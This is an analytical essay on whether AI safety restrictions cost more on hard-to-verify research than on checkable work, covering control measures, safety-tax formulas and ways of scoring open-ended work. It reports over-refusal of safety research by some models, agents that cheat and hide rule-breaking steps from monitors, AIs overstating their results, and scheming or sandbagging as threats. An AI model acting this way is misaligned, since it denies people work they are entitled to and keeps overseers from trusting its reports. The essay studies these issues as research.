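# Do safety restrictions on AI cost more on hard-to-verify work than on checkable work?

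## Safety restrictions, checkable work and the question of cost

Companies that develop large AI models limit what their models may do. They train a model to decline certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its actions on a computer, and block its access to some tools and files. Together these limits make up a restrictive control regime. They are meant to prevent misuse and contain a model that behaves badly, but they also hinder legitimate work. It is an open question whether they hinder open-ended research more than work that a computer can check.

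Suppose a computer security researcher gives a model two jobs. The first is to repair a script that comes with forty automated tests, six of which fail. The second is to read three one-page outlines for next year's project and judge which direction is best. A filter for cyberattack requests flags both jobs because the script and the outlines contain the word "exploit". The developer sends flagged requests to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback. The researcher can see within a minute how many of the six tests still fail. For the outlines, the weaker model writes a fluent page in favour of the second one, and the researcher has no quick way to tell whether the stronger model would have picked another, or whether that pick would have been better. The loss on the outlines is harder to see, but it isn't necessarily larger.

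### Five restrictions

In refusal training, the developer collects requests that it does not want the model to answer, pairs them with examples or ratings of good refusals, and adjusts the model's weights until the model declines such requests on its own. The model learns the boundary from examples, and nobody can read that boundary from the weights, so the model also declines some legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones, a problem called over-refusal. This also affects research requests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of Anthropic's Claude models frequently refused to engage with some of the safety work.

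A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and scores how likely each is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or falls back to a weaker model. The developer can move the threshold without retraining the main model. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Apart from adding a small delay, the classifier affects only the exchanges it flags.

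Monitoring matters most for agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer on their own. Another model or a person reads the record of the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of sabotage or theft. If this happens afterwards, it does not affect the agent's work until a flag leads someone to intervene. Requiring the monitor to approve each step beforehand slows every step, and one false positive can halt a run that was going well.

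A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which the agent may have no internet connection, a fixed set of installed programs and write access to a single folder. How much these limits harm the work depends on what the job needs. The agent can probably write the script and run its forty tests just as well inside the sandbox. A judgment about research directions will be worse if the model can't look up what other groups have published, though much less so if the researcher has pasted the relevant papers into the request.

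When human approval is required, the agent asks a person before it deletes files, spends money or starts a large computation, and then waits for an answer. This takes the approver's attention and leaves the agent idle, and approvers who face too many prompts may start approving them without checking. But someone who knows the project will sometimes catch a mistake, and the improvement in the work could even outweigh the lost time and attention.

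### What makes work hard to verify

A task is checkable if someone can judge its result reliably and with little effort. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* breaks this into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, is stricter about reliability. It requires a checking program that is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions, and that shows no failures over hundreds of repeat runs.

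Programming, the usual example of checkable work, is only partly checkable. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes whether code passes a specific test from whether it fulfills a specification, and classes the second as hard to verify. The researcher's script could pass all forty tests and still drop a column of data that none of them covers.

"Hard to verify" covers several different problems. In the simplest case, a right answer exists but takes a lot of skilled labour to establish, as with the soundness of a long proof or the factual claims in a research report. Even that labour may not settle the question. *DeepFact* (2026) planted claims with known answers among those that specialists with PhD-level training had to verify in AI-written research reports, and concluded that expert verification is unreliable. The experimenters made a checkable task out of this hard-to-verify material by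 altering real sentences to create the false claims. They then only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is far easier than verifying an arbitrary claim from scratch.

Other work gets its answer late. A research direction may prove itself in two years, a corporate strategy in five. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ties this delay to expense, with a formula for the cost of having a human check a task:

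$$c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $S$ is the checker's experience, $w(S)$ the wage that such experience commands, and $t_{fb}$ the time until feedback arrives. If wages rise faster than in proportion to experience, so that $w(S)=w_0S^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta>1$, the cost becomes $w_0S^{\zeta-1}t_{fb}$. It then grows with the delay and also with the experience the job demands, and frontier research is expensive on both counts.

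One way to deal with the delay is to wait and then compare ideas with what the field went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from a body of earlier papers, then compared them with what human researchers building on the same papers published in 2026. The agents' proposals matched the human papers much less closely than the human papers matched one another. The gap was smaller for finding the directions that the field took up than for turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued. This comparison is useful but imperfect evidence, because a field can spend a year on the wrong thing.

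Waiting helps less when competent people disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, a task close to the one with the three outlines. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only pairs with high agreement, filtered for strongly confident judgments. Even on the remaining 92 pairs, human researchers agreed with the labels only an estimated 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 60%. Researchers presumably disagree more about unselected proposals.

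*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem, using $\delta_u$ for the amount of subjective disagreement on a task. If $\delta_u=0$ and an efficient verifier exists, disagreement adds no noise to the verifier's score. If $\delta_u>0$, judges score the same answer differently, with a variance proportional to $\delta_u$, and any fixed verifier will be wrong according to some judge. A larger budget can pay for more judges, which makes the average score steadier, but it doesn't make the judges who disagree with that average wrong.

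Finally, there may be no agreed standard to apply. *Good Benchmarks* tells task writers to reject jobs such as "make this game more fun". Its test for an agreed standard is that two experts who read the task separately should write checks that pass the same solutions. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal was met. The researcher's second job has some of both problems. "Best" might mean most likely to work, most important if it works, or most suitable for a team of four.

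Research includes many checkable tasks, so the distinction between checkable and hard-to-verify work doesn't neatly match the one between research and other work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes "number-go-up tasks", research problems with a numeric and easily verified output, such as measuring how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety training. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

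Some of what researchers call taste can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixed the research problem in advance and had each model design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out so that programming skill would not affect the result. It measured taste by serial experimental compute, so a model that reaches a human expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test covers designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, but not choosing the problem, which is what the three outlines call for.

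Hard-to-verify work also need not be long or difficult. If one of the three outlines depends on data that nobody can obtain, an experienced colleague will reject it in a minute. Some largely checkable work, on the other hand, is enormous. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions a model that moved Bun, a large piece of software for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in a week. The same essay suggests that a task that looks unverifiable today may look that way partly because of what current models happen to be good at. Comparing week-long research projects that need the internet with ten-minute coding exercises that don't would therefore mix the effect of checkability with the effects of length and tools. If the research concerned viruses and the code concerned web pages, the comparison would also include the effect of subject matter.

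### The safety tax and the asymmetry

The useful performance lost because of a safety measure is its safety tax, or alignment tax. (Some writers use the term for spending on safety relative to spending on capabilities, which is a different quantity: a filter can be cheap to build and still ruin a lot of work.) If $U_0$ is the usefulness of the model's work without the restriction and $U_R$ its usefulness with it, then

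$$T=\frac{U_0-U_R}{U_0}$$

and the asymmetry is the difference between the two kinds of work under the same restriction:

$$A=T_{\text{hard-to-verify}}-T_{\text{checkable}}$$

A positive $A$ means that hard-to-verify work loses a larger share than checkable work. Because $T$ is a share, it has no units, so we can use it to compare repaired scripts with research judgments.

In an invented example, a model repairs 80 of 100 scripts without the filter and 76 with the filter and its fallback, so $T=4/80=5\%$. The model also makes 100 choices among three outlines, and a panel of experts later endorses its pick 70 times without the filter and 63 times with it, so $T=7/70=10\%$. The asymmetry is 5 percentage points.

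That answer depends on which score counts as zero usefulness. Random picks among three outlines would match the panel about 33 times in 100. If only matches above that level count as useful, $T$ on the outlines becomes $7/36.7$, or 19%, and the asymmetry nearly triples to 14 points, although neither the model nor the filter has changed. $T$ is meaningful only if zero on the scale marks useless work, and for judgment tasks it isn't obvious where that point is. It also isn't obvious that a panel's endorsement measures usefulness.

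What $U$ ought to stand for depends on who is asking. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* comes from a group that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be untrustworthy. It offers three definitions for a developer that is reasonable but in a hurry:

- Usefulness is the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. Its counterpart, safety, is the probability that the developer's own AI causes none through misaligned actions.
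- Usefulness is effective serial speed, the developer's rate of progress towards its goals compared with the rate if it ignored the risk from its own AI's actions altogether.
- Usefulness is the expected value of the outcome if the model is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developer. Safety is then the expected value if it is.

The third definition, what the restrictions cost when the model is in fact well behaved, fits single tasks best. A control evaluation, which tests both the useful work a restricted model does and the harm it could do, can estimate this cost directly. The first definition is too remote from individual scripts or outlines to be used to score them.

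Effective serial speed fits the formula for $T$ most simply, since $U_0$ is 1 by construction. Redwood's example is a safety measure that slows the developer as much as a 20% slowdown of all its resources, both labour and computing power. Then $U_R=0.8$ and $T=20\%$, and a year's progress takes fifteen months. But this figure covers the whole organisation and weights tasks by their consequences. A failed script repair may set work back by an afternoon, whereas Baig and colleagues point out that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. Picking a worse outline seven times in a hundred could slow a laboratory far more than four unrepaired scripts, or hardly at all if the top two outlines were about equally good.

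The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the choice of measure, even on a single set of tasks. The experimental taste of frontier models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 by Sherburn's compute multiplier, but the doubling time is 14.6 months by the same models' final scores.

### Two claims about the cost

People who say that safety restrictions weigh more heavily on research may mean that the same restriction costs more on hard-to-verify work (that is, $A$ is positive), or that hard-to-verify work is subject to more restrictions. Either could be true without the other, but both would give a researcher the same complaint.

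Write $R_c$ for the restrictions that a developer actually places on checkable work and $R_h$ for those it places on hard-to-verify work. The gap that users experience then splits into two parts:

$$T_h(R_h)-T_c(R_c)=\big[T_h(R_c)-T_c(R_c)\big]+\big[T_h(R_h)-T_h(R_c)\big]$$

The first bracket is the asymmetry, and the second is the loss from the additional restrictions. In the invented example (with the first, simpler scale), suppose the developer also requires human approval at several points in open-ended research, which raises the loss there from 10% to 20%. Users now see a gap of 15 percentage points between research and code. The asymmetry accounts for only 5 of those points, and the other 10 would disappear if the developer dropped the approvals.

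There is some reason to expect the second claim to hold. frmsaul notes that anyone can measure how well a number-go-up task was done, which makes such tasks suitable even for AIs that people do not fully trust. A developer who reasons this way would let agents run freely where tests can catch bad work and add monitors and approvals where they can't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts nearly the opposite for expert oversight, which it expects companies to skip when a check costs more than the budget for it. By that reasoning, the work that is hardest to verify gets less human review, unless the law or the consequences of failure lead companies to raise the budget.

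Redwood Research raises a complication for both predictions. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may adopt whichever measures satisfy those groups, even if other measures would provide more safety for the work lost. How restrictions vary across kinds of work could then depend more on what outsiders can easily demand and check than on anyone's estimate of $T$.

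## Why hard-to-verify work might lose more, and why it might not

### Where a check can stand in for a restriction

A developer who can test an AI's work and discard whatever fails has less need for monitors and approvals than one who has no test. This argument assumes that these restrictions are meant to guard against bad work, that the test catches bad work, and that developers loosen the restrictions once they have a test.

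People who write about automating alignment research (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) often reason this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. They call this work "comparatively safe to automate" because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgment, determine whether a method works. For contrast, they cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which concerns tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these tasks, and they expect errors on them to go undetected even if no agent attempts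 sabotage.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting safe work from models that may be scheming when people can test the work empirically or check it formally than when evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing. The latter kind of work, which he calls conceptual research, includes philosophy, futurism and overall safety strategy.

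Even on checkable work, a check replaces only some of the restrictions. Chen and colleagues had a monitor approve the code for every method before an agent could train with it, and they used the operating system to block the agents' access to some test data. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide a rule-breaking step from the monitor. A developer also can't tell from forty passing tests whether the agent copied a password file along the way. Carlsmith's plan for possible schemers therefore requires robust checks of the output, measures against sandbagging (deliberately withholding good work), and limits that stop the model from copying itself elsewhere or manipulating people.

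Even if errors in hard-to-verify work are dangerous, it also doesn't follow that models should be restricted more there. Bowkis and colleagues worry about honest mistakes. An agent that misreads what an experiment implies does nothing that a sabotage monitor would flag, and taking away its internet access won't correct the misreading. They discuss training agents on similar tasks that are easier to supervise, or breaking a hard judgment into parts that people can assess. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and predicts that control will become infeasible once systems are capable enough. It therefore examines how to make AIs trustworthy on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check.

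### The economics of measuring and restricting

Economists formally modeled the tradeoff between checking and restricting long before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer (the principal) who sees only a noisy measure of a worker's (the agent's) effort.

With a single task, let the worker's effort $t$ be worth $t$ to the employer and cost the worker $ct^2/2$. The employer observes effort plus a random error and pays a fixed wage plus $b$ for each unit of measured output. The worker raises effort until another unit costs as much as it pays, so $ct=b$ and $t=b/c$. Because the worker dislikes risk, noisy pay has an additional cost of $rb^2s^2/2$. The joint gain to both parties is then

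$$\frac{b}{c}-\frac{b^2}{2c}-\frac{rb^2s^2}{2}$$

which is largest when

$$b=\frac{1}{1+rcs^2}$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the best incentive, $r$ the worker's aversion to risk, $c$ the rate at which additional effort becomes more burdensome, and $s^2$ the variance of the measurement error. Perfect measurement ($s^2=0$) gives $b=1$. With $r=c=1$, an error variance of 1 gives $b=0.5$, and a variance of 9 gives $b=0.1$. Tripling the typical error from 1 to 3 therefore cuts the best incentive to a fifth, which also reduces the worker's effort.

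Most jobs have several parts, so an incentive also affects which parts the worker attends to. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, so the best contract may be a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", since an employer can also direct a worker's attention by taking away the alternatives.

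In their model of such constraints, the worker has private activities that benefit nobody else, and the employer can ban each one or allow it but can't ration it. Time spent on them comes entirely out of the main job. Suppose that an hour in the main job produces 1, and that a private activity is worth 1.6 to the worker in its first hour, 0.8 in the second, 0.4 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. The worker keeps at it for as long as the next hour is worth more than $b$:

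| Incentive $b$ | Hours on the private activity | Private value | Lost from the main job | Net effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | loses 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | gains 0.2 |

(The private value matters to the employer because a worker who gets it will accept a lower fixed wage.) So the employer should allow the activity where measurement is good and ban it where measurement is poor. The example takes $b$ as given, but Holmstrom and Milgrom get the same pattern when the employer chooses pay and permissions together. This pattern would explain why a salesperson on commission has more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. It also fits earlier research on electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives.

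This supports the claim that hard-to-measure work attracts more restriction, but not that a given restriction does more harm there. In the example, the same ban does harm where output is easy to measure and helps where it is hard to measure.

It is debatable how well this applies to AI. The model considers bans on activities that benefit only the worker. An AI agent's search for ways to raise its score without doing the task is comparable, but its internet use isn't, because it may go online either to cheat or to find the paper that answers the question. The worker in the model also fears risk to his wage, and an AI agent has no wage. That difference matters less, because Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker who wastes effort manipulating the measure can create exactly the same incentives as one who fears risk, and AI agents do manipulate measures.

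### Failures that somebody notices

A different argument does support the view that restrictions harm hard-to-verify work more. An agent can try again when a repair fails its tests, but people may not notice when a restriction weakens a judgment, so they don't ask for another.

Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 60%, for both repairs and judgments. With one attempt, both kinds of work lose 25% of their successes. Then suppose the agent can make up to three independent attempts at each repair, stopping when the tests pass. It succeeds 99.2% of the time without the restriction and 93.6% with it, a loss of under 6%. The judgments still get one attempt and lose 25%, so the asymmetry is about 19 percentage points even though the restriction lowers the success rate of every attempt equally.

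For this to work, the tests have to be accurate, each attempt has to take little time and computing, and the attempts must not all fail for the same reason. An agent whose sandbox lacks a necessary library will fail every time. The restricted agent needs 1.56 attempts per repair on average, compared with 1.24 without the restriction, so part of the loss takes the form of extra time and computing.

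Weak work on hard-to-verify tasks probably goes unnoticed, at least for a while. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes seeming to make decent progress on such tasks and realising later that the AI had been much less useful than it appeared. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but its ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated and overstated its results looked better.

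But these failures can be explained without safety restrictions. Redwood Research mainly blames training that rewards the wrong things on hard-to-check tasks. More generally, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, a model would do worse at judging outlines than at repairing scripts even with all filters and monitors off. Its judgments would be less useful with or without a restriction, and the safety tax could be large, small or zero. A researcher who gets a shallow answer about the outlines can't conclude that a filter caused it.

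Bowkis and colleagues observe that later work usually exposes mistakes that nobody noticed at first, reliably in physics and less so in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment researchers can't count on this, because developers could deploy a dangerous model based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone finds the mistake. The consequences of a weakened judgment therefore depend a lot on how soon someone acts on it. A team that chooses poorly among the three outlines might waste a year, or it might see the problem within a month and switch.

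### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Many restrictions require the developer to predict what the work will need. An agent repairing a script needs the libraries it imports and little else. But the decisive fact for an agent choosing a research direction may be a failed experiment in a neighbouring field, reported on a website that nobody thought to permit. If hard-to-verify work involves more of this exploration, a fixed list of sources and tools should harm it more than it harms checkable work.

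Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, found some evidence that fixed procedures harm exploration. They had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. During development they tried a prescribed sequence in which an agent proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran quick tests, trained the model and analysed the results. The agents did worse with this sequence than with no workflow, because it pushed them from a plan straight into full training. Without it, they first ran small experiments to test an idea's main assumption. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that too much structure "hurt their progress badly".

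Copying all findings into each agent's own sandbox worked better than giving the agents a search tool, because they came across results they wouldn't have known to search for. This resembles the argument about unlisted sources. Still, both observations come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale. They also imposed the workflow to help the agents, so its effects are only indirect evidence about safety measures.

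This work was also checkable, which counts against the idea that restrictions do more harm to hard-to-verify work. A remote program scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 0.97 of the gap, while the best method that two researchers tuned by hand over seven days closed 0.23. So limits on process can worsen results even when a computer grades them, if finding a good result takes exploration.

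Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he discusses Einstein's theory of relativity. It was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and its mathematics. His category depends on how people can evaluate the work, regardless of the kind of thinking behind it. Some hard-to-verify work also needs no exploration, such as judging the outlines when the relevant papers are already in the request.

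Structure can also help. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents specific starting ideas from experienced researchers did not improve performance. The effect seems to depend on what a rule fixes and whether the agent can abandon it, so it is hard to generalize about "process limits".

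### Why checkable work could lose more

Checkable agent work is often long, and every step gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $f$, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f=0.1\%$ and $n=500$, the chance of at least one flag is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. For a judgment that takes ten steps, it is about 1%. If every flag stopped the run and wasted all its work, the long runs would lose 39% of their useful output and the short judgments 1%, an asymmetry of minus 38 percentage points.

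That is close to a worst case. False alarms tend to cluster, since a file full of security terms may set off the monitor every time the agent opens it. If false alarms came in bursts of ten, with the same average number per step, only about 5% of the long runs would contain any. The damage also depends on what happens after a flag. A note in a log that someone reads later doesn't slow the agent down, and a pause from which the agent can resume delays it by a few minutes.

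Automatic checking makes long runs more practical. Chen and colleagues could let five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours because a separate program scored whatever they produced. The freedom that the first argument attributes to checkable work therefore also exposes it to more false alarms. But a research project of 500 steps would face the same 39% risk, so the effect depends on the length of the run, not on whether the work can be checked.

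Some of the work that developers have most reason to restrict is highly checkable. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something forbidden, such as reading a protected file, and a tester can run it and see whether the file opens. A filter for cyberattacks is likely to flag legitimate work of this kind, and retrying won't help if the filter flags the same request every time. Jailbreak research also necessarily involves harmful requests, yet Chen and colleagues could score it with benchmarks. AI development is sensitive because it could speed up the creation of more dangerous systems, but Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt called it "pretty verifiable" on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

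Much judgment work involves no restricted subject. If the three outlines were about bird migration, filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be unlikely to flag them. Conceptual research can also need very few tools, so a tight sandbox hardly limits a model that is only criticising an argument. Carlsmith suggests that conceptual research might even be easier to automate than empirical research in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for real-world experiments.

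Carlsmith himself discusses an exception, alignment research. Some people worry that it requires AIs to think about especially dangerous topics, such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. He agrees that this counts against automating it, other things equal, but thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because ordinary training exposes frontier models to these topics anyway. A developer who disagreed and blocked the topics would hinder all alignment research, including the parts that benchmarks can score.

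### Observations that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would vary whether agents can check their work while keeping everything else, including subject matter and difficulty, the same. Agents would fix a large set of broken scripts that come with tests. Half the agents could run the tests and retry, the other half couldn't see them, and researchers would score every final script with the same tests. They would do this with and without the restriction. If the restriction reduced the success rate by a larger proportion when the tests were hidden, noticing errors and retrying would explain at least part of the larger loss on hard-to-verify work. The experiment wouldn't cover tasks on which experts disagree.

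The other explanations predict different things:

- If false alarms are the cause, losses should grow with the number of steps, and research and coding runs of equal length should lose about the same.
- If subject matter is the cause, moving the outlines from software exploits to bird migration should remove most of the loss, even though the judgment is just as hard to verify.
- If missing sources and tools are the cause, opening up internet access should help exploratory work of both kinds, including work with a numeric score, and do little for a judgment whose relevant papers are already in the request.
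- If weak training is the cause, the judgments should be poor with every restriction switched off, and switching the restrictions on should make little difference.

If developers place more restrictions on hard-to-verify work, we should see this in their settings, and running a research agent under the coding agent's permissions should close much of the gap. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that when somebody invents a reliable benchmark for a task that used to depend on expert opinion, developers should start to loosen the restrictions on it, even if the task and the AI model stay the same.

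## Measuring a performance loss when there is no answer key

To calculate a safety tax, researchers first have to score the work. They can score a script repair by counting the tests that pass. For a research report or a choice among three outlines, they have to ask people or models to judge the work, or wait to see how it turns out.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a weighted list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Experts write one for each task, a grader marks every item as met or unmet, and the score is a percentage.

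Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, built a test of this kind from 100 research requests that people had sent to Perplexity, an AI search company. Each rubric has about 39 criteria, roughly half of them on factual accuracy, and a model judge gives the verdicts. With $w_i$ as the weight of criterion $i$, the score for a report is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0,w_i)}$$

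limited to the range from 0 to 100%. Errors have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. If a rubric offers 10, 10 and 5 points and deducts 10 for a false claim, a report that earns both tens but makes the false claim scores 10/25, or 40%.

Graders can miss any loss that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. If a sandbox keeps the model from finding a failed experiment that the experts hadn't heard of either, the model's report gets the same score without it. Zhong and colleagues also kept only requests for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer, so DRACO covers open-ended work that is easier to grade and has little bearing on the three outlines.

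The score also depends on the judge. Anthropic regraded DRACO with Claude Opus 4.6 because the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that the choice of judge can shift absolute scores by 10 to 25 points while preserving the order of systems. The order changed slightly across the three judges that Zhong and colleagues tried. The top four systems kept their positions, but OpenAI's o3 research agent and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places.

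A stable order doesn't make the gaps stable. Here are two of the top four systems, with the safety tax that would follow if they were a single model without and with a restriction:

| Judge | Perplexity's agent (Opus 4.5) | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gap | Implied tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

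All three judges prefer the same system, but the performance loss could be 11% or practically nothing. Knowing which system is better therefore isn't enough to calculate the loss, let alone the difference in loss between hard-to-verify and checkable work.

### Comparing two pieces of work blind

Graders often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to score either one. In a blind pairwise comparison, they see the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, then pick one or declare a tie. Their choices are combined into a win rate. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents this way. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

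The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version, GDPval-AA, on 220 of these tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model does each task once, and one of three model judges compares two anonymised submissions. A statistical fit then turns all the wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. On the standard scale a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of $d$ points gives an expected win rate of

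$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by about 42 points. Since $10^{-42/400}=0.785$, the win rate is $1/1.785$, or 56%.

A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner was. Suppose a filter ruins 3 reports in 100 and leaves the other 97 unchanged. The restricted model would beat the unrestricted one on half of the 97 and none of the 3, for a win rate of 48.5%. That is a deficit of about 10 Elo points. The leading models' ratings in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* have 95% confidence intervals of about ±18 to ±27, so the leaderboard would probably not show that three users' reports were ruined.

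Elo ratings also can't go into the formula for $T$, because they have no meaningful zero. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by assigning one model a rating of 1600. If it had chosen 600, the same gap would be a much larger share of every rating. Comparing both versions of the model with a fixed human reference can avoid this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) measures success this way, as the share of tasks on which the AI's work ties with or beats an expert's. A share of zero means the AI's work always loses to the expert's, though such work can still be useful.

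Combined ratings can hide a loss in one part of the work. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, combines a rubric score with pairwise ratings for analysis and presentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a combined rating of 1694, against 1685 for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was 45 points ahead on analysis and 77 behind on presentation. A restriction that made the analysis worse and the presentation better could leave the combined rating unchanged.

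### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes a model's answers can be scored against experimental results. In the ProteinGym Hard test, a model ranks mutated proteins by how well they will function, and graders correlate its ranking with laboratory measurements. The grading is quick only because laboratories had already taken those measurements.

For new work, somebody has to carry out a project, and the measure might be its revenue or whether its main experiment succeeded. Patwardhan and colleagues call economy-wide outcomes lagging indicators, since technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. By the time a research direction has produced results, the developer will have replaced both the model and the filter. The team will also have followed only one of its three outlines, so it can't observe what a better choice would have produced. Projects also fail for many reasons,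 so the outcomes of a few provide little evidence about a filter's effect.

### How far to trust the judges

The best model judges agree with experts about research ideas about as well as experts agree with one another, which is only moderately. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts and matched their agreement with one another on every quality except soundness, the hardest to agree on. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between two experts on 50 proposals, and 0.51 to 0.59 between the top three judges and the experts' average. That comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores. On GDPval's professional tasks, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66%.

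Noisy votes can produce a reliable ranking. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 expert votes on research ideas. Pairs of experts agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality, but rankings based on random halves of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

This averaging works if the graders' mistakes are largely independent, but model judges seem to share some of theirs. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts agreed on the overall usefulness of literature reviews 86% of the time. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, even where they matched the experts poorly. The paper attributes their agreement to a shared preference for surface polish. This is a serious problem for measuring fallback, because such judges overlook the loss when a weaker model writes a fluent page about the wrong outline, and adding more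 of them won't help.

Researchers may be able to make scores more reliable by asking narrower questions, at the risk of no longer measuring judgment. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two model judges scored 26 answers, a tiny sample. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 on whether an answer combined at least two papers, which a judge can check by counting, but showed essentially no agreement on the most holistic criterion.

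Some very high agreement figures come from an easier test. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators read a model judge's scores and reasoning and accepted 97.5% of them as reasonable. They didn't first score the reports themselves, so the figure can't be compared with the correlations above.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that on tasks with correct answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agree with rankings by accuracy. Judges therefore don't simply reward style, at least when one answer is right and another wrong. It's less clear that this holds for tasks on which experts disagree.

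### How many trials it takes

Even with a perfect judge, small losses take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks without a restriction and 47% with it, a tax of 6%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. If every trial uses a new task, the number needed in each condition is

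$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With $p_1=0.50$ and $p_2=0.47$, this is $7.84\times0.499/0.0009$, or about 4,350. A standard correction for counting whole successes brings it to roughly 4,400, so the experiment needs 8,800 trials in total. With 220 tasks per condition, the smallest drop that researchers could detect this reliably is about 13 points.

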